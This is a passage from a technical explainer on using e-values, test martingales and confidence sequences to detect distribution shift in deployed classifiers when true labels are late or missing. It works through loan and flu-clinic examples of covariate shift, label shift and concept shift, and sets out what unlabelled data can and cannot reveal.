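# Anytime-valid e-values for detecting distribution shift when true labels are missing or late

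## Distribution shift, missing labels and e-values

Distribution shift is a change in the data a machine-learning model receives after deployment, relative to the data its developers used to build and test it. A model that ranks loan applicants well in one year may rank them badly two years later because different people apply or the economy has changed. Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal the problem, but outcomes often arrive too late or not at all. A monitor then has to rely on weaker evidence and check it continually, which breaks the guarantees of ordinary statistical tests. E-values are a measure of statistical evidence that remains valid under continual checking.

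Let X be an input, here a loan application listing income, debts and employment history, and let Y be its label, here whether the borrower defaults within a year. A classifier uses X to predict Y. Its developers hold a reference sample, which is data from the period when the model worked as intended, usually with labels. After deployment, inputs arrive one at a time and the model classifies each one immediately, but the true labels arrive later or not at all. The lender learns the outcome of a January loan the following January, and never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Hospitals learn the true diagnosis of patients who have a biopsy or come back, but hear little about the rest. Cost can also keep labels scarce. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, give the example of evaluating language models,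 where human annotations are expensive but unlabelled inputs and machine annotations are plentiful.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. For example, a lender that opens a branch in a university town gets younger applicants with little credit history, but applicants who give the same information on their forms are as likely to default as before.

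Under **label shift**, the label frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed. For example, more patients have flu in flu season, but flu patients have the same symptoms as in summer.

Under **concept shift**, the relation from input to label changes. In a recession, for example, people with the same income and debts default more often than before. Tenzer and colleagues use the term more strictly, also requiring the distribution of inputs to stay fixed.

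Under the looser definition, the categories overlap. Suppose that 80% of flu patients have a cough and 10% of other patients do. If the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 30%, the probability that a coughing patient has flu rises from 30% to 77%. P(y | x) has changed even though the rate of coughing in each group has not. The terms "covariate shift" and "label shift" are therefore useful because they specify what stays constant, which a monitor can use in place of the missing labels.

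In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) call both assumptions about what stays constant unverifiable and often unrealistic. In an epidemic, for example, the prevalence of a disease rises, but the pathogen may also mutate and partly effective drugs may alter the symptoms, which violates both assumptions at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas also point out that many shifts do no damage. In one of their illustrations, two classes form well-separated clouds of points and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a model that separated the clouds before the shift still separates them afterwards. They therefore test for harmful shift, a change that raises the model's expected error beyond a stated tolerance. Where the data may keep drifting, they track the running risk, which is the expected loss averaged over all time steps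 since deployment.

### Why an ordinary test fails under repeated looks

Suppose a lender's model flagged 20% of applications as risky in the reference period. The flag is the model's own output, so a monitor can count flags without waiting for labels. A textbook test compares the observed share of flags with 20% and rejects if the gap is too large to be explained by chance, with the threshold set so that a false rejection happens 5% of the time. That 5% rate holds for one test at a sample size fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a monitor that tests after every application.

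Tests on nearly the same data usually agree, so each new look adds less than 5% to the chance of a false alarm, but that chance keeps growing. The standardised gaps at sample sizes n and m (with n smaller) have correlation √(n/m), so looks at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 applications are almost independent. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one tends to 1 if monitoring continues for ever with looks spaced this way. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, reach the same conclusion for typical tests: anyone who collects data until the p-value falls below the threshold will reject a true hypothesis with probability one. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice back to William Feller, who saw it in research on extra-sensory perception in 1940,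 and to Francis Anscombe, who in 1954 called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the effect in an appendix. They simulate tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and compute a lower confidence bound for that rate at an error level of 10%. A false alarm is a bound above 0.6. They compute one version of the bound with the normal approximation from the central limit theorem and the other with bets of the kind described below. When they draw fresh data for each of 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000 and check the bound once, both versions keep the false alarm rate within 10%. They then draw 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tosses, recompute the bounds as the data come in, and count the sequences that have had a false alarm so far. The share of such sequences quickly passes 10% for the normal approximation but stays within 10% for the betting bound.

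They also try the traditional repair, which is to split the 10% allowance among the looks. If the allowance halves with each look, and a look happens every 25 tosses, the interval stops shrinking as data accumulate, because the critical value grows roughly with the square root of the number of looks and cancels the gain from the larger sample. An allowance that falls with the inverse square of the look number gives a tighter interval, but the betting bound is tighter still at every sample size they examine. Splitting the allowance makes the interval wider than necessary because it ignores the overlap in data between looks.

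### E-values and fair bets

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to find evidence against. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions for the data. "Each application is flagged with probability 20%, independently of the others" is a simple null, a set with one member. "The flag rate is at most 20%" is a composite null, a set with more than one.

An e-value for a null hypothesis is a nonnegative statistic E whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. Large values count as evidence against the null, and the reason is Markov's inequality, which takes one line. Fix an error level α. Since E is never negative, E is always at least 1/α times the indicator of the event E ≥ 1/α. Taking expectations under any distribution P in the null gives

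$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[E] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P\!\left(E \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P\!\left(E \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha .$$

At α = 5% the line to cross is 20.

An e-value is also the payoff of a bet. Ramdas and Wang describe a Forecaster who believes the null and a Skeptic who does not. Skeptic pays one dollar for a ticket that returns E dollars once the data are observed. If E has expectation at most 1 under the null, Forecaster has no reason to refuse the sale. If Skeptic ends up with 20 dollars, either something unlikely has happened or Forecaster is wrong about the data.

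In monitoring, the bets follow one another. Four terms fix the rules.

- A *filtration* is the growing record of what the monitor knows, written $\mathcal{F}_0, \mathcal{F}_1, \mathcal{F}_2$ and so on. For a model with late labels, $\mathcal{F}_t$ holds the first t inputs, the predictions on them, and whichever labels have turned up.
- A bet is *predictable* if it depends only on $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$, that is, on what the bettor knew before observation t.
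- A *stopping time* is a rule for stopping that uses only the record so far, such as "stop when the wealth reaches 20" or "stop on the first bad Monday".
- A *test martingale* is the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1, never goes below zero, and makes only predictable bets that are fair under the null: $\mathbb{E}_P[M_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = M_{t-1}$. If the bets may also be unfavourable, so that "=" becomes "≤", the wealth is a test supermartingale.

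The flag rate is 20% under the null, and the bettor suspects it is 40%. A natural bet multiplies the wealth by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation at a 40% flag rate divided by its probability at 20%. A flag multiplies wealth by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a non-flag multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Under the null the expected factor is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. The bet is also valid for the composite null "at most 20%", because a lower flag rate only makes the expected factor smaller.

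After t applications with S flags, the wealth is $2^{S} \times 0.75^{\,t-S}$. Eight flags in 14 applications give 256 × 0.178, or about 46, well above the alarm threshold of 20. Since one application can at most double the wealth, it was already above 20 after application 13, and a monitor would have raised the alarm by then.

Predictability requires the bettor to choose each bet before seeing the observation, and the guarantee fails without it. A second bet, on a flag rate of 10%, multiplies the wealth by 0.5 on a flag and 1.125 on a non-flag, and it is also fair. A bettor who picks the better of the two bets after seeing each observation multiplies the wealth by 2 on a flag and 1.125 on a non-flag. The expected factor under the null is then 1.3, and because the wealth grows at every step, it is certain to pass 20 within 26 applications. It is easy to break predictability by accident, for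 instance by tuning a drift detector on the data it then scores.

### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality covers one look at a time chosen in advance. The result that covers all looks at once goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville in 1939. For a test martingale M and any α between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(\text{there is some } t \text{ with } M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha \quad\text{for every } P \text{ in the null.}$$

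Suppose the bettor stops betting at the time τ when the wealth first reaches 1/α, so that the wealth is frozen from then on. Not betting is also a fair bet, so the frozen wealth is still a test martingale and its expected value at any time n is still 1. By Markov's inequality, the frozen wealth at time n is at least 1/α with probability at most α. If the original wealth has reached 1/α by time n, the frozen wealth at time n is at least 1/α, so the probability of reaching 1/α by time n is also at most α. This holds for every n, and letting n go to infinity shows that the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

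The monitor therefore checks the wealth after every observation and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. Industrial process control commonly uses a weaker guarantee that bounds only the average run length, the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The α bound is slightly loose because the wealth usually jumps past 1/α instead of hitting it exactly. Ramdas and colleagues regard this loss as second-order and the bound as quite tight in practice.

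If a guarantee holds at every stopping time, we also don't need to know why data collection stopped. Ramdas and Wang give the example of eight coin tosses, 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1, from an experiment whose plan nobody recorded. The p-value for a fair coin is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times, but 0.078 if it was to toss until five heads in a row, so the same data are significant at the 5% level under only one of the plans. A bettor who had bet on an 80% chance of heads would have multiplied their starting money by about 10.7 under either plan. Monitoring a deployed model is similar to the unrecorded experiment, since people look at dashboards when they have time or when a customer complains.

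If a monitor's wealth reached 25 last month and is 3 today, last month's alarm was justified, but 25 is not an e-value for today because the peak was chosen after seeing the data. The peak can instead be reported as its inverse, 1/25 = 0.04, which is a p-value valid at all times. The betting strategy can also change partway through, since Ramdas and Wang prove that a bettor can stop one e-process at any stopping time, look at the results, design a new e-process for the data still to come, and multiply the two.

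### E-processes, and how they differ from martingales

An e-process for a null hypothesis is a nonnegative sequence $E_0, E_1, E_2, \dots$ with $\mathbb{E}_P[E_\tau] \le 1$ for every stopping time $\tau$ and every distribution $P$ in the null. Every test martingale is an e-process, because by optional stopping its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1. Ville's inequality also holds for e-processes. To prove it, we apply the definition at the first time the process crosses the threshold, or at time $n$ if that comes earlier, and then use Markov's inequality.

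Not every e-process is a test martingale, and the difference matters when the null contains many distributions. A test martingale must be fair at every step under every distribution in the null. An e-process only has to never exceed some test martingale for each distribution, and that martingale can differ between distributions. Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process as the smallest wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each member of the null, all played on the same data.

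An e-process need not be a martingale or a supermartingale, as an example with two games shows. Suppose the lender accepts two constant flag rates as normal, 20% in ordinary business and 60% during a debt-relief campaign, and the null is that one of them holds throughout. The bettor suspects 40% and plays against both rates, starting each game with a wealth of 1. In the game against 20%, a flag multiplies the wealth by 2 and a non-flag by 0.75. In the game against 60%, a flag multiplies it by 2/3 and a non-flag by 1.5. The e-process is the smaller of the two wealths. After one flag the wealths are 2 and 0.67, so the e-process is 0.67. If the true rate is 20%, the next application is probably a non-flag, which would bring the wealths to 1.5 and 1 and the e-process to 1. The expected value of the e-process at the next step is 0.89, which is above 0.67. A martingale or supermartingale cannot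 have an expected gain under the null, so this e-process is neither. It is still valid when the true rate is 20%, because it never exceeds the wealth in the game against 20%, which is a test martingale at that rate.

Some nulls can be tested only with this extra room. One is exchangeability, the hypothesis that the order of the data carries no information, which is very close to "nothing has changed". It contains so many distributions that, if the bettor sees the full record of the data, bets that are fair under all of them at every step can never gain. Ramdas and colleagues give two ways around this. The bettor can play many games at once and report the smallest wealth, as above, or can bet using a coarser record of the data, where gains may be possible even if they are impossible on the full record.

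### Growth as the measure of power

Validity is easy to achieve. A sequence that always equals 1 is an e-process for every null, but it never raises an alarm. A good e-process must also grow when the null is false, so we need a way to measure growth.

Expected wealth is the wrong criterion for choosing a bet. Suppose the null flag rate is 20%, as before, but the true rate is 40%. A bettor who stakes everything on "flag", which Ramdas and colleagues call betting the farm, multiplies their wealth by 5 on a flag and loses it all on a non-flag. This bet is fair under the null (0.2 × 5 = 1), and its expected factor under the true rate is 2, compared with 1.25 for the likelihood ratio. But the first non-flag reduces the bettor's wealth to zero, and no later evidence can restore it.

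Wealth is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and by the law of large numbers that sum grows in proportion to the expected logarithm of one factor. The quantity to maximize is therefore the growth rate per observation, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log E]$, where Q is the true distribution. Ramdas and Wang call this e-power when E is a single e-value. A factor of zero has logarithm minus infinity, so this criterion rules out bets that could lose all the wealth. The time to reach the alarm line is roughly log(1/α) divided by the growth rate. For independent observations from Q and a simple null P, no e-process grows faster in the long run than the likelihood ratio. Its growth rate equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, the standard measure in information theory of how far apart two distributions are.

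In the flag example, log 20 is about 3.0, and the table below shows how the bet on 40% performs at various true rates. The last two columns are for a bettor who knows the true rate.

| True flag rate | Growth per item, betting on 40% | Items to reach 20 | Best possible growth | Items to reach 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (null) | −0.092 | – | 0 | – |
| 25% | −0.042 | – | 0.007 | about 406 |
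| 30% | 0.007 | about 456 | 0.028 | about 106 |
| 40% | 0.105 | about 29 | 0.105 | about 29 |
| 50% | 0.203 | about 15 | 0.223 | about 13 |

Under the null, the typical wealth shrinks by about 9% per item, even though its expected value stays at 1 because a few runs reach very high wealth. The 25% row shows a more serious problem. The flag rate has changed, but the typical wealth still shrinks, because a bet on 40% grows in the long run only when the true rate exceeds about 29%. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the guess about the shift is poor, but the detection delay, the number of observations between the start of a shift and the alarm, depends heavily on that guess.

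One remedy is for the bettor to estimate the flag rate from the items so far and bet on that estimate before seeing each new item. This is allowed because the estimate is predictable. Ramdas and Wang show that under mild conditions such a plug-in bettor achieves the same long-run growth rate as one who knew the true flag rate from the start. The raw estimate needs some smoothing, because a bettor who sees no flags in the first three items and bets that flags are impossible loses everything at the first flag.

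A comparison in Ramdas and Wang suggests that a test can allow constant checking without losing much power. The best fixed-size test needs 280 tosses to tell a fair coin from one with 60% heads, with both error rates at 5%. Abraham Wald's sequential test stops as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or falls to 0.05. In Ramdas and Wang's simulations, it has slightly higher power and needs 139.3 tosses on average when the coin is biased. It saves tosses by stopping early when the data are clear. Part of the saving comes from being able to give up on finding a bias when the ratio falls to 0.05. A drift monitor lacks this option, since there is no reason to stop monitoring while there is no sign of drift.

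At a fixed sample size, anytime validity makes the e-value weaker evidence than an ordinary p-value. For eight flags in 14, the one-sided p-value is 0.0024, while the inverse of the e-value is 0.022, nine times as large. The p-value gives stronger evidence if someone fixed the sample size at 14 beforehand and looked at the data once.

### Averaging and confidence sequences

If E and E′ are e-processes for the same null, so is their average. At any stopping time, E and E′ each have an expected value of at most 1 under the null, so (E + E′)/2 does too. They don't need to be independent, so they can come from the same data. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, present the ability to merge e-values by averaging as a main advantage over p-values. The weights can be unequal if the bettor fixes them before seeing the data. Ramdas, in *Game-theoretic statistics and sequential anytime-valid inference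 (SAVI)*, adds that for e-values with arbitrary dependence, a weighted average is the only way to combine them that cannot be improved upon.

Successive factors can be multiplied because each has an expectation of at most 1 under the null, given the past. But the product of two e-values from the same observation may not be an e-value. For example, squaring the factors of the flag bet gives 4 and 0.5625, with an expectation of 1.25 under the null, which exceeds the limit of 1.

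The bettor can hedge against a poor guess of the flag rate by averaging, for example by putting half the money on 30% and half on 40%. After eight flags in 14 items, the two halves have multiplied by 11.5 and 45.6, so the total has multiplied by 28.5, which is still above the threshold of 20. If the true rate is 30%, the combined wealth is never less than half that of a bettor who put everything on 30%, so at that bettor's growth rate the hedge delays the alarm by at most about 25 items. A bettor who put everything on 40% would wait some 350 items longer than necessary. Statisticians call this averaging the method of mixtures, and it extends to spreading the money continuously over all possible rates. It also works across signals. A monitor that follows ten features of the input with one e-process each can raise the alarm when the average reaches 20, however strongly the features depend on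 one another. The average reaches 20 if a single e-process is at 200 or if all ten are at 20.

An alarm answers yes or no, whereas an operator often wants to know how large the flag rate or the error rate has become. A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals that all contain their targets at once with a stated probability, say 95%. E-processes yield one by inversion. For each candidate value θ, run an e-process $E^\theta$ for the null hypothesis that θ is the true value, and keep the candidates that the evidence has not yet ruled out:

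$$C_t = \{\theta : E^\theta_t < 1/\alpha\}.$$

The true value is excluded only if its own e-process ever reaches 1/α, which by Ville's inequality happens with probability at most α. False candidates don't add to this error probability, so testing many of them requires no correction.

For the flags, spread the bettor's money evenly over all rates q between 0 and 1 and play against every θ:

$$E^\theta_t = \frac{\int_0^1 q^{S}(1-q)^{t-S}\,dq}{\theta^{S}(1-\theta)^{t-S}}.$$

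With eight flags in 14, the wealth against θ = 0.2 is about 33. That is less than the 46 reached by the bettor who happened to choose 40%, but still enough to exclude 20%. The values of θ with wealth below 20 form an interval from about 22% to 88%, while the standard exact interval for a single look at 14 items runs from 29% to 82%. The first interval is wider on both sides because it remains valid even if someone recomputes it after every application and acts on whichever result looks alarming. It assumes that the flag rate is constant. If the rate drifts during monitoring, no single θ is the true value, and the interval has to be for a moving target such as the average rate so far, which requires a different e-process.

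## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

An alarm about the flag rate is evidence that the applications have changed. The lender can infer something about defaults from it only by making assumptions about the change.

### When the inputs look the same

Two hospitals could have patient records with the same mix of ages, symptoms and blood results, even though a disease is more common at the second hospital because of a local cause that nobody records. In this example, both hospitals use the same classifier, which flags 24% of patients at each. Two thirds of the flagged patients have the disease at either hospital. Among unflagged patients, about 5% have it at the first hospital and 25% at the second. The disease rate is therefore 20% at the first and 35% at the second, and the classifier is wrong about 12% of patients at the first and 27% at the second. Nobody can tell from the records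 alone which hospital they came from.

The same is true of one hospital before and after a pure concept shift, where P(y | x) moves and P(x) does not. A monitor without labels decides when to raise an alarm from the reference sample, the new inputs and perhaps some random numbers of its own. If the distribution of the input stream stays the same, these ingredients have the same joint distribution with and without the shift, so

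$$P_{\text{shift}}(\text{alarm}) = P_{\text{no shift}}(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha .$$

The left-hand side is the monitor's power, its chance of raising an alarm when there is a shift to detect. It equals the false alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor collects and whatever betting strategy it uses. Adding the model's confidence or the disagreement between two models doesn't help, because these are also functions of the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this limitation to diagnose shifts. An alarm from a monitor that uses labels, with no alarm from one that uses only inputs, points to a concept shift.

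In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) simulated a change in labels alone, using 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. A logistic regression trained on loans from 2008 scored loans from the next ten years, while four monitors tracked the inputs, the scores, the entropy of the predictions and the model's confidence. Solozobov then flipped the default labels of 3% of loans in the first year, rising to 25% from the fifth year on, and left the inputs unchanged. The flips changed none of the metrics in any year. This was certain in advance because none of the monitors uses labels, and Solozobov presents the result as a check that no label information had leaked into the pipeline.

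The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in P(y | x) "real drift" and a change in P(x) "virtual drift", and notes that only virtual drift matters when there are no labels. The two often occur together. For example, a recession may make borrowers with the same finances riskier, and it also lowers the incomes on application forms. Without labels, a monitor can detect the lower incomes but not the change in risk.

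### Why label shift makes inputs informative

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients for several months and then 5% in January. The classifier is the same, so the inputs must have changed, but that change alone doesn't show that pneumonia has become more common. Label shift is a natural assumption here, since a patient with pneumonia may well have the same X-ray findings in January as in August.

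Under label shift, P(x | y) is fixed in the sum

$$P(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

If the label frequencies P(y) also stay the same, so does the input distribution P(x). A change in P(x) therefore implies a change in P(y). Tenzer and colleagues rely on this step when they use their imputed e-statistic to bet on predicted labels.

The converse needs one more condition. Write p(y) for the old label frequencies and q(y) for the new ones. A change in frequencies leaves no trace in the inputs if

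$$\sum_y \big(q(y)-p(y)\big)\,P(x\mid y) = 0 \quad\text{for all } x .$$

This can't happen if the class distributions are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only when all the weights are zero. Two classes meet this condition whenever their inputs have different distributions, but with three classes that is not enough. Suppose a clinic records only whether each patient coughs, and that 80% of patients with flu, 45% of patients with a cold and 10% of everyone else do. Initially 20% of patients have flu and 20% have a cold. If the colds disappear and flu rises to 30%, the share of patients who cough is 31% both before and after. The share stays the same because the cough rate for colds is halfway between the other two rates, and the patients with colds are replaced by equal numbers with flu and with neither illness.

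Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, prove that the new label frequencies can be recovered if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent. Without linear independence, two different sets of frequencies can fit the inputs equally well. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) relaxes label shift by letting the input distributions of all classes change by a common factor h(x) from a specified family of functions. Its proof that the data determine both h and the new label frequencies still assumes linear independence.

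### Estimation from a confusion matrix

Comparing whole input distributions is hard when the input is an X-ray. Lipton and colleagues compare predicted labels instead. Let ŷ be the prediction of a fixed classifier. It depends on the true label only through the input, so if P(x | y) is fixed, the probability of each prediction given each true label is fixed too. Hence

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y).$$

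The left-hand side comes from counting predictions on new inputs. The labelled reference sample gives the probabilities p(ŷ | y), which form the classifier's confusion matrix. This leaves a system of linear equations for the unknown q(y), with one equation per class.

For a flu classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8, which flags 80% of patients with flu, and a false-positive rate of 0.1, there is a single unknown, the prevalence π:

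$$\text{flag rate} = 0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{\text{flag rate} - 0.1}{0.7}.$$

The method requires label shift, a reference sample containing every class that will appear in deployment, and an invertible confusion matrix. The classifier can be biased and inaccurate as long as the matrix is invertible, which with two classes means that the sensitivity differs from the false-positive rate. Under these conditions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the label frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of predicted labels have changed.

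This is the standard statement of the method in machine learning, though not the first. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator for screening tests in 1966. They added error bounds and evidence that the method works on images. In one experiment, they removed some of the fives from a set of handwritten digits and used an ordinary two-sample test to compare the classifier's outputs before and after the removal. With half of the fives gone, this test had more power than a kernel test on the raw images, and a better-trained classifier increased its power further.

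Reducing each prediction to a class also discards information. Garg, Wu and colleagues compare the confusion-matrix estimate with a maximum-likelihood estimate that uses the classifier's probabilities. They first calibrate these probabilities so that, for example, 30% of the patients given a 30% probability of flu have it. The squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate can be 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

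### The cost of betting on predictions

Suppose flu prevalence rises from 20% to 40%. The flag rate rises from 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. A bettor who knows both rates multiplies their wealth by 0.38/0.24 ≈ 1.58 on a flag and by 0.62/0.76 ≈ 0.82 otherwise. The expected growth per patient, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), is

$$0.38\,\log\frac{0.38}{0.24} + 0.62\,\log\frac{0.62}{0.76} \approx 0.048 .$$

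The bettor needs roughly 3.0/0.048, or 62, patients to reach 20. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) uses the same approximation for tests that wait for true labels. With true labels, the bettor makes the earlier bet on a rate that rises from 20% to 40%, which yields 0.105 nats per observation and needs about 29 observations. Each prediction is therefore a little less than half as informative as a label, but 62 inputs may arrive in an afternoon, while 29 confirmed diagnoses may take weeks.

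The reason for the loss is that the bettor has to average over an unknown label. With labels, the best bet pays 2 for a flu patient and 0.75 for anyone else. Given only an input x, the best bet under label shift is

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = 2\,P(\text{flu}\mid x) + 0.75\,P(\text{no flu}\mid x),$$

where the probabilities are those of the reference period. Two thirds of flagged patients had flu in that period, so a flag pays 2 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1/3 ≈ 1.58, as before. The less certain the classifier is, the closer the two payoffs are to 1. If its sensitivity were only 0.4 and its false-positive rate 0.3, the flag rate would move from 32% to 34%, and the bettor would need about 3,300 patients. The confusion matrix would still be invertible.

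A monitor that reduces its data to a score can also miss changes that are visible in the data. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) studies test martingales that bet on the rank of each new score among earlier ones. If the observations are independent and a shift leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, no such martingale can detect it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new data splits exactly into a part that the scores retain and a part that they lose. In the flu example, the flags retain 46% of the divergence between the old and new patients' data, including labels. The lost part is zero if the score is the likelihood ratio between the old and new distributions, but computing that score requires knowing in advance which shift to look for.

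### One flag rate, several explanations

Now suppose that flu prevalence stays at 20%, but a second virus is spreading and the classifier misclassifies it as flu, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.275. The flag rate is again 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.38. The bettor's wealth still reaches 20 after about 62 patients, and the confusion matrix still gives an estimated prevalence of 40%, which is now double the true value.

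Covariate shift is another possible explanation. Suppose cough is the only input and the classifier flags everyone who coughs. A health campaign may have urged people with a cough to visit the clinic, without changing the probability that a patient who coughs has flu. The table shows what each explanation implies when the flag rate is 38%. In the reference period, the prevalence of flu was 20%, the share of flagged patients who had flu was 67%, and the error rate was 12%.

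| Explanation | Flu prevalence | Flagged patients who have flu | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift: more flu, same symptoms | 40% | 84% | 14% |
| Covariate shift: more coughing patients, same risk given a cough | 29% | 67% | 16% |
| Second virus: same flu, more false positives | 20% | 42% | 26% |

The inputs are the same in all three rows, so no analysis of them can tell the rows apart. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knows the full reference distribution and the full distribution of new inputs can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y | x). No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. In their example, which has the same structure as the first two rows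 of the table, the proportions of a mixture of two bell curves change, and the error depends on whether the cause is label shift or covariate shift.

Inputs with more detail than a single yes-or-no flag can sometimes rule out label shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the reference sample to the estimated label frequencies and comparing the result with the new inputs. If the second virus also causes a rash that no patient in the reference sample had, no reweighting will reproduce it, and the monitor can reject label shift. A good match doesn't confirm label shift, because covariate shift can produce the same mixture of inputs. With only a yes-or-no flag, the check can rarely reject label shift, because every flag rate between 10% and 80% corresponds to some prevalence.

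True labels make it possible to separate the evidence for different kinds of shift. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) constructs one test martingale from the labels and another from how each example ranks among examples with the same label. The first measures the evidence for label shift, and the second measures the evidence for what the paper calls concept shift, which here means a change in the inputs within a label, as with the second virus. Their product is a test martingale for exchangeability. In the flu clinic, even a modest number of diagnoses among flagged patients would help distinguish the three explanations, because each implies a very different share of flu among those patients.

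### Three null hypotheses

A monitor might therefore test any of three nulls:

- **Inputs unchanged:** P(x) is the same as in the reference period.
- **Label frequencies unchanged:** P(y) is the same as in the reference period.
- **Error not increased:** there has been no harmful shift in the sense of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

None of them implies another, as the flu classifier shows. Its tolerance of 5 percentage points allows an error rate of up to 17%.

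| What happens | Flag rate | Flu prevalence | Error rate | Nulls that remain true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24% | 20% | 12% | All three |
| Flu doubles, with the same symptoms | 38% | 40% | 14% | Error not increased |
| A second virus causes coughing | 38% | 20% | 26% | Label frequencies unchanged |
| A new flu strain infects 15% of patients, none of whom cough | 24% | 35% | 27% | Inputs unchanged |
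| Flu causes half as much coughing, and a second virus doubles coughing among the rest | 24% | 20% | 28% | Inputs and label frequencies unchanged |

The last row is the hardest case for a monitor, because even the exact input distribution and label frequencies would not reveal that the error rate has more than doubled. Concept shift can also be harmless. If the share of coughing patients who have flu rises from 67% to 90% and nothing else changes, the classifier's error rate falls from 12% to about 6%.

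The false-alarm guarantee applies only to the null hypothesis being tested. An e-process for "inputs unchanged" will almost certainly raise an alarm when flu doubles. That alarm is correct about the inputs, but as a warning of increased error it has a false-alarm rate close to 100%. This could easily happen with the unaltered Lending Club data. Solozobov measures input drift with the population stability index, which compares two histograms, and sets the alarm threshold at 0.25. The index was 0.51 in 2009 and 1.00 in 2010, although the default rate was 13% in both years.

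A monitor without labels can still test "error not increased" if an added assumption allows the error rate to be calculated from observed data. Under label shift, the flu classifier's error rate is 0.1 + 0.1π, where π is the prevalence. This exceeds 17% when the prevalence is above 70%, or equivalently when the flag rate is above 59%. Under covariate shift, with cough as the only input, the error rate exceeds 17% when the flag rate is above about 42%. At a flag rate of 50%, a monitor should therefore eventually raise an alarm under the covariate-shift assumption but not under the label-shift assumption.

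## Testing whether the inputs have changed

Of the three nulls, "inputs unchanged" is the easiest to test because it requires neither labels nor an assumption about how labels relate to inputs. A rejection shows that the inputs have changed, but not necessarily that the model's error has risen. The test assumes that inputs arrive in random order when there is no shift. If a clinic sees mostly children on Mondays and mostly pensioners on Tuesdays, the monitor can raise a useless alarm by correctly detecting this routine change.

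### Scores and ranks

An X-ray has too many dimensions to rank, so the monitor first reduces each input to a single number, its score. Two common scores come from the classifier's own output probabilities. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Predictive entropy measures how evenly they spread over the classes:

$$H(x) = -\sum_y \hat p(y\mid x)\,\log \hat p(y\mid x).$$

A two-class prediction of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20, and one of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. Entropy tends to rise on blurred or unfamiliar images. The scoring rule has to stay fixed so that only a change in the inputs can change the scores. A model that updates itself on incoming data breaks this condition.

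The monitor then ranks each new score among the others. Put the n reference scores and the first t new scores into one pool, including the newest score $s_t$. The conformal p-value of $s_t$ is

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{\text{scores in the pool below } s_t\} + U_t\,\#\{\text{scores in the pool equal to } s_t\}}{n+t},$$

where $U_t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. With nine reference scores and a first new score that exceeds seven of them, p is (7 + U)/10, a random point between 0.7 and 0.8. The random number breaks ties, including the tie of the new score with itself, and makes p continuous.

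If the scores are exchangeable, every order of arrival is equally likely. The newest score is then equally likely to have any rank in the pool, so p is uniform between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent, because the order in which the first nine scores arrived doesn't help predict where the tenth will rank. Bets against exchangeability can gain on a coarser record like these p-values.

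### Learning how to bet

A simple bet on the p-value multiplies the wealth by

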